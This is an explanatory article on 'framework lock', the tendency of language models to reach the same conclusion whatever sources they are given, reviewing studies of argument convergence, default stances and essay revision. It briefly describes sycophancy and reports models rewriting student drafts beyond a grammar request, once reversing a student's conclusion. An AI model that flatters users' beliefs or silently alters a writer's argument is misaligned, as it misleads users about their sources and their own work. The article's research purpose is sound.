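# Framework lock in large language models: why a model given rich materials can still converge on one predetermined argument

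## What framework lock is

Framework lock is the tendency of a large language model to reach the same conclusion, by the same line of argument, whatever sources a user supplies. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs trained on a very large body of text that write by predicting how a text continues. People routinely give these programs a question and a stack of documents and ask for a report or a policy memo. The documents should shape the answer, but under framework lock the model uses them only as a source of quotations and figures for a conclusion it would have reached without them.

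Suppose a city council wants to know whether to make its buses free. An official asks a model for an essay on the question and supplies ridership counts from a trial, the transit agency's budget, a survey of low-income riders, a statement from the drivers' union, and articles by two economists who disagree. The official submits the identical prompt thirty times. The wording varies, and so do the documents quoted. Yet in every essay the model argues that the city should improve service first and offer free travel only to poorer riders. It also takes the same steps each time, conceding the appeal of free buses, objecting to the cost, and then proposing the targeted compromise. The official cannot tell whether the documents support that conclusion or whether the model would have reached it with any packet.

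The repetition in the invented bus case is realistic. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) had sixteen models interpret fifteen short psychotherapy cases, thirty times per case. They chose this task because clinicians can defend several readings of the same patient. Yet one model's sixteen interpretations of a case amounted, on average, to only 1.43 distinct ones, on a measure that counts near-duplicates as roughly one item.

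### How a model produces a text

A model generates text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole text *y*, given a prompt *x*, is therefore a product with one factor per token, as *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) sets out:

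p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

A run is one fresh generation from a prompt, with no memory of earlier runs. Because each token is drawn at random from the model's predictions, two runs of the same prompt can diverge at any token, and each then continues from different text. Thirty runs could in principle produce thirty different essays.

A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities, so lowering the temperature makes the most likely token even more likely. For example, two candidate tokens with probabilities of 70% and 30% at temperature 1 have probabilities of 89% and 11% at 0.4, the setting that Vega-Barbas and colleagues used. At zero, the software should always pick the most likely token, but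 some variation remains in practice. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* reports a test of five commercially hosted models, configured to be deterministic, in which accuracy still varied by up to 15% across ten runs. Low temperature is one ordinary reason for repetition, so the setting is the first thing to check when thirty essays match.

The prompt includes the user's instructions, question and source packet, which is the set of documents for the model to work from. The documents can affect the essay only by changing the probabilities of its tokens, and they do not alter the model itself. The model's own contribution comes from its training, which has two broad phases.

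In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant using examples, human preferences and reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that score well). *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes both phases for Olmo 3, a model family whose developers publish the training data and the intermediate versions. Pretraining used 6 trillion tokens. For the version that reasons step by step, post-training began with about 2.3 million worked examples written by two other models, continued with about 200,000 pairs of answers, one of each pair treated as better, and ended with reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. The post-trained versions gave less varied answers than the base model they started from.

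Training leaves a model with a prior on any given question, which is the spread of theses it would produce with no sources supplied. A thesis here is the main conclusion that a text defends. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the tension between prior and prompt with two examples. If a model is told that Harry hugged Voldemort and is asked how friendly the two are, one would expect the Harry Potter text in its training to weigh heavily on the answer. If it is told that Susie hugged Alia, it has little besides the hug to base an answer on. A contested public question is more like the first case, since a model has been trained on many essays about free buses, or at least about subsidies, before it is given the council's packet.

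### The two conditions

A model shows framework lock on a question when its run-to-run variation and source sensitivity are both low. Low run-to-run variation means that the model reaches the same thesis by the same line of argument each time it is given the same prompt and sources. Low source sensitivity means that it keeps that thesis when the sources are replaced with ones that support a different thesis.

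The line of argument belongs in the definition because essays can agree on a thesis for unrelated reasons. If half of the council's essays rejected free buses because of cost and half because of crowding, the documents might well be influencing the arguments, even though the thesis never changed. For simplicity, the arithmetic below tracks only the thesis, but it also applies if each combination of thesis and argument counts as a separate outcome.

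Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, provides a way to keep the two conditions apart. Its basic quantity is entropy, written H, which measures in bits how widely a set of outcomes spreads. If each thesis has probability p, then H is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the theses. Entropy is 0 when one thesis is certain, 1 bit when two are equally likely and 2 bits when four are. Let T be the thesis of an essay and S the source packet behind it. Then:

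H(T) = I(T;S) + H(T|S)

On the left, H(T) is the total spread of theses across the pooled runs from all packets. The last term, H(T|S), is run-to-run variation, which is the spread among runs on a single packet, averaged over the packets. The middle term, I(T;S), is source sensitivity. It is the mutual information between thesis and packet, which measures how much better one could guess an essay's thesis after learning which packet the model had. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the packet doesn't change the probability of any thesis.

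The identity is a standard one, and *L²M* (2025), a paper on long prompts, gives it in the equivalent form I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). *Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same split, dividing a model's uncertainty about the next token into a part that remains within a context and a part that the context removes. Du and colleagues come closest to the present use. They call the mutual information between a context and a model's answer the "susceptibility score" of the question. The score runs from 0, where the context has no influence, up to the full entropy of the answers, where the context fully determines the answer. They computed it for short factual questions preceded by one-sentence contexts, so their definition carries over to essays written from a packet of documents, but their numbers do not.

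H(T) differs from the entropy of the prior. The prior describes which theses a model defends with no packet in the prompt, whereas H(T) pools the runs that had one. A model could defend the same thesis whenever it works without sources and still follow every packet faithfully, in which case it would have a narrow prior but no framework lock. Experiments that supply only a question therefore provide evidence about the prior but not about source sensitivity. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports one such experiment, on the convergence of essays by different models on a few arguments.

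### A worked example

Three imaginary models write many essays from each of four source packets, which are equally likely to appear in the prompt. Two packets support thesis A and two support thesis B. Every essay defends either A or B.

| Model | Essays from packets that support A | Essays from packets that support B | Total spread (bits) | Source sensitivity (bits) | Run-to-run variation (bits) |
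|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | 95% defend A | 95% defend A | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Responsive | 95% defend A | 95% defend B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Noisy | 50% defend A | 50% defend A | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The 0.29 is the entropy, in bits, of a 95-to-5 split, the sum of −0.95 log₂ 0.95 (0.07) and −0.05 log₂ 0.05 (0.22). It is also the locked model's total entropy, because that model's split is the same for every packet. The responsive model has the same 95-to-5 split within each packet, but the favoured thesis changes with the packet. Pooled over all four packets, its essays divide evenly between A and B, which gives a total entropy of 1 bit. Variation within packets accounts for 0.29 bits of that, and the packet accounts for the other 0.71. The noisy model's essays also divide evenly, but the packet accounts for none of their entropy.

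Testing the locked and responsive models on a single packet that supports A would not distinguish them, because each would defend A in about 28 or 29 of 30 runs. Low source sensitivity alone does not identify a locked model either. The noisy model is just as insensitive to its sources as the locked one, but it has no settled thesis.

Real models can fall anywhere between these extremes. Suppose a model defends A in 95% of runs when the packet supports A, and still in 70% of runs when the packet supports B. Its total spread is 0.67 bits, of which 0.58 is run-to-run variation and only 0.09 is source sensitivity. The sources influence this model, but rarely enough to change the verdict. Framework lock is better treated as a matter of degree, with no natural cut-off.

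The numbers also depend on the choice of packets. Replacing one of the B-supporting packets with a third that supports A lowers the responsive model's source sensitivity from 0.71 to 0.56 bits, although the model has not changed. Du and colleagues acknowledge the same limit on their own score, which is computed from a sample of contexts that may not represent every use. Mutual information also doesn't measure whether the thesis changes in the right direction. A model that argued for B whenever the sources supported A, and for A whenever they supported B, would match the responsive model's 0.71 bits, so a test has to check separately that the thesis moves toward what the documents support. It also has to sort real essays into theses and estimate both quantities from a limited number of runs.

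### When agreement is no fault

If all four packets supported A, the responsive model would defend A in 95% of runs on every packet. Its source sensitivity would be zero and its row in the table would be identical to the locked model's, even though nothing would be wrong with it. When the evidence supports one thesis, a careful reader should want thirty matching conclusions, and a model that varied its theses for the sake of variety would be misreporting its sources.

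Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) make a broader case along these lines in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*. They sort tasks into eight kinds by the type of variation a user would value. A factual question with one correct answer calls for none, a mathematics problem allows different methods but not different results, and a request for advice or opinion allows different views. They warn that a system that pursues variety indiscriminately could misrepresent historical events. In a scheme like this, the kind of task a question belongs to depends partly on the source packet that comes with it. "Should the city make its buses free?" asks for an opinion when it stands alone, but if the attached documents all report the same failed trial, the range of defensible answers shrinks.

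So repetition alone cannot reveal framework lock. Vega-Barbas and colleagues ran into this limit in their psychotherapy study. They could largely rule out one explanation for the convergence they found, that the models were choosing from a fixed list of therapeutic schools. But they could not rule out that the models share habits from similar training, or that the cases allow fewer readings than their author intended. They write that separating these two explanations would require varying the material while keeping the same models. For a single model and a single question, that means changing the source packet.

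### Neighbouring ideas

"Framework lock" is an informal name. The relevant research uses other terms, several of which overlap with framework lock but don't mean the same thing.

The closest related concept is mode collapse, the loss of variety in a model's output that often follows post-training. *Verbalized Sampling* traces much of it to human raters who favour familiar text, and *PRISM* (2026) notes that it appears as repetition in open-ended writing and as recurring solution patterns in reasoning tasks. Researchers usually measure mode collapse by how much outputs vary when a prompt is repeated, so it is close to the first condition for framework lock but does not cover the second. The responsive model in the table, for example, produces a narrow range of theses on each packet but still follows its sources. Less variety is not always worse, since Karouzos and colleagues found that part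 of the drop after post-training came from removing wrong answers.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes sycophancy as producing responses that fit the user's stated or implied beliefs, often at the expense of truth. According to *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), the usual tests vary a signal from the user, such as a stated opinion or repeated pushback, and check whether the model's judgement shifts. A test for framework lock varies the documents instead. One model can have both faults, with a thesis that follows the user's opinion and ignores the documents. The two can also be mistaken for each other. If the council official mentions in the prompt that free buses sound like a waste of money, and keeps that remark in the prompt each time the documents change, a sycophantic model will reject free buses every time and look locked.

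"Lock-in" is the term most similar to "framework lock", but its meaning is the most distant. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu, He and colleagues use it for a state of society in which certain beliefs are dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. They propose that this results from a feedback loop in which models learn beliefs from people, repeat them with an air of authority, and then learn again from the people they have influenced. In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system all estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and also listens to the AI, whose estimate already contains that person's earlier opinion. People thus count their own evidence twice, and the AI passes the inflated confidence on to everyone else. Let N be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ how much the AI trusts each person, and λ₂ how much each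 person trusts the AI. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, everyone's estimate converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the group is certain to miss the truth. With a hundred people and one AI, trust levels just above 0.1 on both sides are enough to cause this failure.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in records of real conversations with GPT models. They found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of what users wrote after new versions were released, although in some cases diversity rose over time. The loop operates across a population, over months or years, through repeated retraining. Framework lock needs only one fixed model and a change of documents, so it can be tested for in an afternoon. The two mechanisms are also opposites in how much the AI absorbs from its users. In the formula, the AI helps to entrench a false belief because it absorbs so much from them, and if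 λ₁ were zero, the product could never pass the threshold. A model with framework lock absorbs too little from what its user supplies.

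## How often models make the same argument about a contested question

A model that disregards its source packet must rely on its prior, so it matters how narrow models' priors are. Kim and colleagues measured this by comparing five models' essays on contested public questions with essays that human writers had published on the same questions. They looked for convergence, which they call argument collapse, in main arguments, supporting arguments and essay structure.

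The human essays came from two publications. Kim and colleagues used 195 debates from Room for Debate, a *New York Times* feature that ran until 2018, in which several invited writers each answered the same question in a short essay. About half of the debates asked yes-or-no questions, and the 1,039 essays had a median length of 352 words. The researchers added 61 forums from *Boston Review*, a magazine that commissions replies to a lead essay. The 448 replies had a median length of 1,150 words. The researchers left out debates whose natural answer would change within about a year, because a model writing in 2026 might differ from the human writers just from having newer information.

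GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 wrote 23,381 essays on these questions. All five ran at temperature 1, so a low temperature setting cannot explain any repetition, and none could search the web. They wrote under three conditions:

- **Question only.** The prompt gave the debate question and a target length, and told the model to write as a well-informed person would have on the original publication date. For the *Times* debates, each model wrote as many separate essays as there were human writers.
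- **Diverse set.** A single prompt asked for all the essays at once and told the model to vary the stance, central claim, supporting arguments and flow as much as possible.
- **Position-guided.** The prompt added a sketch of one human writer, consisting of an anonymised background, a main argument and a tone, and the model wrote the essay as that person.

No condition included a source packet, so the results describe the models' priors and not their source sensitivity.

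### Matching one argument with another

Two essays can make the same argument without sharing a sentence, so counting repeated arguments requires judging what each essay means. Kim and colleagues used another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to do this. It first reduced each essay to a list of supporting arguments and one main argument, a one-sentence statement of the essay's overall claim, often with the chief reason for it. One of the researchers checked the results for 30 human-written essays and found that all 30 main arguments and all 134 supporting arguments were faithful to the text.

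Gemini 3 Flash then compared the main arguments within each debate in pairs and gave each pair one of four labels. In the invented examples in its instructions, two arguments are "equivalent" if both support a four-day week for town staff because a pilot kept productivity steady and reduced sick leave. They have "strong overlap" if both support making electric scooters park in marked bays, but one adds fines and the other adds a map of free spaces. They have "weak overlap" if both favor less traffic on a main street, but one supports removing car lanes and the other supports raising parking prices. Opposing answers are always "different". For most of the results, only "equivalent" and "strong overlap" count as a match.

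Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs of main arguments. They chose the same label for 72% of pairs and agreed on whether the arguments matched for 90%. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with each researcher about matches on 93% of pairs, so it was about as reliable as a person on the distinction that matters most. However, the definition of a match is fairly generous, because two essays that share a proposal can count as making the same argument even if they differ on the details.

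### The unique rate

An argument is unique if it matches no other argument from the same group in the same debate, where a group might be the human writers or the five models. A large group offers each argument more chances to find a match than a small one does. To compare groups fairly, Kim and colleagues calculate what share of arguments would be unique in a random sample of fixed size *m*. For a group G with |G| arguments, in which argument *i* matches dᵢ others, the unique rate is:

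U_m(G) = (1/|G|) × Σᵢ [ C(|G| − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(|G| − 1, m − 1) ]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, or zero when b is larger than a. The fraction in square brackets is the probability that a sample containing argument *i* contains none of its matches. The unique rate is the average of that probability over all arguments.

Suppose that four of five essays on bus fares propose free travel for poorer riders only, and the fifth proposes free travel for everyone. At m = 5 the sample includes all five essays, so the four matching arguments are never unique and the fifth always is. The unique rate is 1/5, or 20%. At m = 2 each argument is compared with only one other. Each of the four has a 1/4 chance of being compared with the fifth and counting as unique, while the fifth is still certain to be unique. The rate is then (4 × 1/4 + 1)/5, or 40%. Because the same essays score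 twice as high in the smaller sample, the groups need a common *m*. For main arguments, Kim and colleagues set it to the number of human writers in the debate, up to a maximum of five.

A unique rate near zero means that almost every argument recurs, but more than one argument may be recurring. If three of the five essays made one argument and two made another, every essay would have a match and the rate at m = 5 would be 0%, the same as if all five made the same argument.

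### Agreement between models

In the *Times* debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the arguments models made when given only the question. In the *Boston Review* forums, the rates were 78.6% for the human writers and 18.4% for the models, and the human rate was higher in 58 of the 61 forums. The models mostly repeated ordinary arguments. In the *Times* debates, 77% of the repeated arguments matched an argument by at least one human writer.

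One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. According to ArtsJournal's *Why Are Americans Obsessed With Germs?*, the newspaper asked whether the habit is "noble and healthy, or should we relax a little?" and nine contributors replied. The table lists some of the main arguments that Kim and colleagues found. A diverse set counts as making an argument if any essay in it does.

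| Main argument | Human writers (of 9) | Models' question-only representatives (of 5) | Models' diverse sets (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep basic hygiene but give up the anxious pursuit of sterility | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Improve hand washing in order to save lives | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| The obsession began in the 19th century and advertising sustains it | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Ideas of hygiene differ between cultures and cause misunderstandings | 1 | 0 | 1 |
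| Control in suburban life is futile, and peace comes from accepting mess | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Religious purification is mainly a search for the sacred | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Extreme cleanliness cuts people off from one another | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Americans are dangerously inconsistent between private and public spaces | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All five models gave the same kind of answer, that people should keep the useful habits and drop the excess, and none mentioned advertising, religion or suburban life. The answer is reasonable. Gupta (2013), a paediatrician, made a similar case in the *Times* in *There's Such a Thing as 'Too Clean'*. She recalled her parents' saying, "Everything in moderation", and argued that avoiding all germs may weaken the bacteria that help train the immune system.

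The same pattern appeared in a debate about Silicon Valley's influence on Washington. The summaries of all five models' representative essays begin with "While" and contain a concession that technology workers can modernise government services, followed by a warning about democratic accountability or oversight. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the summaries, so some of the shared wording may come from it rather than from the essays.

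The 3.4% measures agreement between models, not how often one model repeats itself. Each model contributes one representative argument per debate. Kim and colleagues choose it by grouping the model's question-only essays that make equivalent arguments, then picking the most central essay in the largest group. If a model wrote nine essays on cleanliness, with four recommending moderation and five each arguing something different, a moderation essay would represent it and the comparison would leave out the variation. Essays drawn at random from each model would probably agree less often. The human essays are not selected this way, since each writer contributes the one essay they published.

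The human writers are also an unusual group. Editors invited them, presumably wanting some disagreement, and nine people picked at random might repeat one another more. Both choices probably widen the gap between 65.3% and 3.4%, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it.

The models might also converge because they had read these debates in training and were repeating what they remembered. Kim and colleagues looked separately at the six most recent *Boston Review* forums, published between May 2025 and February 2026. In these, 84.0% of human main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models' arguments. All six forums appeared after Gemini's training cutoff, but only one clearly appeared after GPT-5.5's and one after Claude Opus 4.7's. The developers of the other two models do not disclose their cutoffs. The gap is still large, which is evidence against memorisation as the main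 cause. But the models' rate here is almost twice their 18.4% across all the forums. With only thirty representative arguments, that could be chance, but familiarity with the older debates may also have added to the convergence.

### Repetition within one model

Studies of stances and beliefs provide evidence on how consistent individual models are. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from late 2024 on 212 political issues. It combined each issue with 1,000 writing requests adapted from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", and sampled five responses to every prompt. A classifier placed each response on a five-point scale from wholly positive to wholly negative about the issue. When prompts described the issues neutrally, every model had a default stance on most of them, meaning that at least half of its responses on an issue fell at the same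 point on the scale. The number of issues with a default stance ranged from 156 to 180 across the models. GPT-4o-mini had the most, and its default was neutral or ambivalent on 69 issues and positive or negative on the other 111.

A default stance that persists across a thousand differently worded requests suggests a fairly narrow prior, but it is a much weaker regularity than thirty essays that share a thesis and a line of argument. Half of the texts is a low threshold, and the classifier recorded stances but not the reasons for them. Some of the consistency is also desirable, because the issues include domestic violence and racial discrimination. Röttger and colleagues could steer the models to express any stance on most issues, although strong defaults were harder to overcome.

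Newer models are also fairly consistent when they choose from a list of answers. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models a 42-question survey on subjects such as human nature, knowledge and the source of morality, ten times each. For about half of the 119 possible answers, either every model chose the answer in every run or no model ever did. The models also differed from one another reliably across runs, which suggests that each tends to return to its own answers. However, survey answers contain no reasoning, so neither study shows how often a single model would repeat a whole argument.

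### Asking for variety

The diverse sets show that the models can produce many more arguments than their question-only essays contain. The share of main arguments that were unique within a model's set was 45% for GPT-5.5, 53% for MiniMax, 58% for Claude, 63% for DeepSeek and 82% for Gemini. The comparable human figure is 62%, slightly below the earlier 65.3% because it uses every human writer in a debate instead of samples of up to five. The comparison with question-only essays is limited because a model writing a diverse set has access to its earlier essays and can avoid repeating them, which it cannot do across separate runs.

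More variety did not bring the models much closer to the range of human arguments. Kim and colleagues grouped matching human arguments into clusters and measured what share of the clusters each model's diverse set reached. Claude reached 50% and Gemini 55%, although Gemini's sets were far more varied. All five models together reached 73.9%. Their combined sets included nearly every argument that several human writers had made (98.1%), but only 67.8% of those that a single writer had made. In a debate on overcrowded national parks, one human writer proposed higher entrance fees to reduce crowding and pay for overdue maintenance, which no model proposed in its diverse set. All five models proposed restricted access and reservations that put preservation ahead of tourism, which no human writer had suggested.

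Depending on the model, between about 40% and 52% of the main arguments in the diverse sets on the *Times* questions matched nothing that a human writer had said. Some of these may be good arguments, since a panel of five or six people will not exhaust a question. But on Silicon Valley's influence in Washington, all five diverse sets included the claim that technology workers joining the government are a necessary corrective for public services, which none of the human writers had argued. The request for variety had produced a second point of agreement among the models.

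Kim and colleagues caution that a more distinctive argument is not necessarily more accurate or more persuasive. The share of unique arguments measures what a reader would encounter across several essays, and a high share could include bad arguments as easily as good ones. The automatic evaluators they tried mostly preferred common arguments to rare ones.

### Stance and structure

On yes-or-no questions, the models also took strong positions less often than the human writers did. Kim and colleagues classified 76.1% of the human essays as strongly for or against, compared with 63.4% of the question-only essays and 66.4% of the essays in the diverse sets. The models favoured "yes" somewhat more often than the human writers did (56.1% to 49.7%), but this lean disappeared in the diverse sets. The difference in firmness is less certain than the difference in main arguments, because only one researcher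 checked the labels, on 20 essays, and agreed with the judge model on 14 of them.

The models' essays also followed a more regular plan. Gemini 3 Flash labelled the role of each paragraph, for example as a thesis, support, a concession, a rebuttal or a proposal. In the *Times* debates, models followed a paragraph of support with a proposal 29.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for human writers. Human writers more often followed it with another paragraph of support (50.5%, compared with 36.0% for models). Asking for a diverse set, or supplying a writer's position, changed the overall plan only slightly.

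Some of this regularity depends on length. In the *Times* debates, the sequence of thesis, support and proposal made up 5.8% of the models' three-paragraph sequences and 1.6% of the human ones, but in the longer *Boston Review* essays it was rare for both. Even there, the models moved from support to proposal more often than the human writers did (17.7% versus 7.2%). The labels for paragraph roles are also less reliable than those for arguments. In a test on 83 paragraphs, Gemini 3 Flash exactly matched two researchers' agreed labels 51.3% of the time, and the researchers had matched each other 54.2% of the time before discussing their differences. The prompt's instruction to engage directly with the issue may also have encouraged a quick opening claim.

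### Supporting arguments

To test whether essays with the same main argument also share supporting arguments, Kim and colleagues selected 16 *Times* debates in which at least three human writers and all five models had made the same main argument. In these essays, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% in the models' question-only essays and 22.9% in their diverse sets. In 16 *Boston Review* forums, where the two groups did not necessarily share a main argument, the figures were 42.2% for the human writers and 16.3% for the question-only essays.

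These rates depend heavily on what counts as a match. If only equivalent supporting arguments count, and strongly overlapping ones do not, the unique rates in the *Times* debates rise to 94.9% for human writers and 60.6% for the question-only essays. The models were therefore mostly repeating the core of a point with different details. How the debates were selected also matters, because when five models already agree on a thesis, they may also give unusually similar reasons for it.

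The human writers' reasons were often tied to particular cases. In a debate about cybersecurity rules, one human writer pointed out that companies could use complex passwords and patch their software frequently. MiniMax wrote that a breach harms the general public as well as the company responsible, a point that would fit many kinds of regulation. Such general points can serve both sides of a debate. On whether sport should allow doping, one model-written essay supported it on the grounds that the current tests favour wealthy athletes, who can afford drugs that escape detection. Another opposed it on the grounds that legal doping would favour wealthy countries. Across 26 yes-or-no debates, pairs of model essays on opposite sides shared 12.7% of their supporting arguments, about twice the human rate of 6.5%. The model essays overlapped this much even though they came from the diverse sets,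 where the prompt asked for different supporting arguments.

The position-guided essays are the closest test of what a model does with supplied material. When five models wrote from the sketch of the same human writer, only 6.8% of their supporting arguments were unique. When one model wrote from the sketches of different writers who shared a main argument, an average of 18.4% were unique, ranging from 15.3% for GPT-5.5 to 22.2% for MiniMax. A new background and tone changed the reasons somewhat, but the essays remained less than half as varied as those by the writers themselves. The sketches also didn't help the models match the human writers' reasons, since the overlap in supporting arguments was 42.9% with a sketch and 43.8% without one.

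The prompt required the models to keep the sketch's main argument, and the sketch contained no facts or documents to support a different one. These figures therefore do not show that the models ignored what they received.

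## What models do with a case file or a draft they are given

Three other studies gave models fuller material than a writer's sketch: short patient histories, students' draft essays, and texts that report several views on an issue. None fully tests for framework lock, but together they show where models follow the material and where they reshape it.

### Reading the same patients

Vega-Barbas and colleagues' psychotherapy study used fifteen invented patient histories of 150 to 200 words each. An experienced psychotherapist wrote them in Spanish, covering depression, trauma, substance abuse and relationship conflict, and left out any diagnosis or treatment plan. The researchers prompted each model to write as a clinical supervisor advising another therapist, and to commit to an interpretation instead of offering a neutral consensus. Each model chose from a list of ten therapeutic frameworks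 (schools of therapy such as psychodynamic or cognitive-behavioural), stated its choice in the opening line, and then interpreted the case in 600 to 800 words.

The analysis covers 7,082 of the 7,200 planned texts. Of the rest, 40 were never received and 78 were unusable, mostly because of errors at the companies hosting the models. The researchers' scale, the effective number of distinct readings, runs from 1 for sixteen identical texts to 16 for sixteen texts with nothing in common.

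Sixteen texts by sixteen different models amounted to 1.69 distinct readings on average, compared with 1.43 for a single model, so adding fifteen models gained only about a quarter of a reading. The real gain may be a little larger because the order of the ten frameworks varied across the single-model texts, which could have made them more diverse. The sixteen models in each comparison all saw the same order.

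These numbers suggest near-total convergence, but there is no human baseline to compare them with. Four therapists rated the histories for plausibility and completeness but wrote no interpretations of their own, so it is unclear whether sixteen human supervisors would have scored 1.7 or 5. Texts about the same patient, written to one template at a low temperature, are also bound to have much in common.

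In each of the experiment's 450 rounds, all sixteen models received the same patient and the same prompt. In the median round, 75% of the models declared the same framework. If one framework had been the favourite in every round, it would have made up at least 37.5% of all the texts, because at least half the rounds had 75% agreement or more. But the most common one, a body-focused approach to trauma, made up only 24.9%. The favourite must therefore have changed between rounds, and the main thing that changed was the patient.

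Vega-Barbas and colleagues also conclude, by a different method, that the case largely determines the framework. They calculated, for each text, what share of the other models had declared the same framework. Differences between patients explained 46.6% of the variation in that share, while differences between models explained 5.1%. The totals for individual models fit this conclusion well. Four models each declared the trauma framework in exactly 120 texts, the number expected if they chose it every time for the four trauma patients and never for anyone else. The paper does not break these totals down by patient, so the match could be a coincidence.

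This counts against reading the study simply as evidence of framework lock. A locked model would keep its framework when the patient changed, but these models mostly agreed with one another and changed frameworks together, as a group of clinicians might if they all thought of trauma therapy for a trauma patient.

Ministral 14B came closer to a fixed habit, declaring the integrative framework, which combines several schools of therapy, in 281 of its 450 texts. Given the same patients, GPT-4o never chose it and Gemma 4 31B chose it twice, so the preference probably came more from Ministral than from the patients. Integrative therapy suits almost any patient, much as a targeted compromise suits almost any policy question. Even so, Ministral chose something else in more than a third of its texts.

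Across all the models, four of the ten frameworks, including the cognitive-behavioural one, together made up 1.8% of the declared choices. This could be due to a bias the models share or to the particular fifteen patients, and the researchers draw no conclusion from it.

A change of framework also does not guarantee a different interpretation. The texts amounted to 1.70 distinct readings in the quarter of rounds where the models agreed least about the framework, and 1.64 in the quarter where they agreed most. The models may have been giving much the same account of a patient under different labels, or the similarity measure may respond mainly to details that every text repeats. The psychotherapist had designed seven of the patients to allow several readings, but the texts about them were no more varied than the rest, though nobody independently checked that those seven were more open to interpretation.

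The study measures run-to-run variation directly by comparing texts that one model wrote repeatedly about the same patient. Its evidence on whether the texts respond to details in the case history is weaker, because each history describes a different patient, who may well need a different framework. A stricter test would keep the same patient and change only the details that favour one reading over another.

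### Revising a student's essay

Unlike a case file, a draft already has a thesis, which an editor should normally preserve. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied 86 essays for or against self-driving cars. University students wrote the essays in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, then revised them in response to an expert's comments. The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with and without the comments, to compare each model's revision with the student's own.

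The researchers converted every draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other, and measured how far and in what direction each essay moved when it was revised. The students' revisions moved the essays a short way in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them much further and in nearly the same direction, into a region where none of the students' essays lay. All three models showed this pattern, though Claude's revisions moved the essays least.

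A model can shift every essay in the same direction without giving them all the same thesis. If it makes every essay more formal, an essay for self-driving cars and an essay against them will shift the same way and may end up as far apart as they began. Some of the shift was clearly stylistic, since the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90% in general revisions.

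Abdulhai and colleagues also found that the models changed some conclusions, and they describe a drift toward support for self-driving cars. One student had written that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks and that America was perhaps not ready. In a grammar edit, Claude changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It still concluded that America was not ready, but added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The researchers offer such cases as examples and do not count how many of the 86 essays changed sides.

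They also report that the shift persisted when they asked for minimal edits, but in this condition they told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar word count, without mentioning minimal edits. That encourages the model to reword every sentence. With this prompt and no expert comments, Gemini moved the essays by 0.347 and GPT-5 mini by 0.240 on the researchers' measure of distance. When prompted to revise for grammar, the models moved them by only 0.039 and 0.051, respectively.

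Adding the expert's comments made the grammar edits much larger. Measured with a different embedding model, which gives smaller numbers overall, the shift rose from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. Many of the comments concerned claims, evidence and reasoning, so it is unsurprising that the content changed when the models were asked to address them as well as correct the grammar. A request for grammar corrections alone seems to leave most of a draft's meaning intact.

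Two other papers provide better evidence that models edit too much. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) compares models' edits with 200 edits that people made to scientific abstracts. When asked to improve the same stretch of text that a person had changed, the models often made wider changes. Explicitly telling them to match the person's scope helped, but they still altered whole sentences more often than people did. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) finds that personal narratives change in similar ways when models revise them, whether the prompt says "improve" or "rewrite". The revised versions used fewer causal connectives, such as "because", and more abstract language. Such changes affect the argument as well as the tone, because they remove some of the writer's explicit reasoning.

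The essay-revision study came close to testing source sensitivity. The drafts took different sides on the same topic, so the researchers could have checked whether each revision's thesis followed its draft. The study's embedding distances are only indirect evidence of that. The study also provides little evidence about run-to-run variation, because it compares revisions of different essays rather than repeated revisions of the same one.

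Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of the second group had the model write a substantial part of the essay. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people who wrote without a model. Kim and colleagues similarly found weaker stances in model-written essays.

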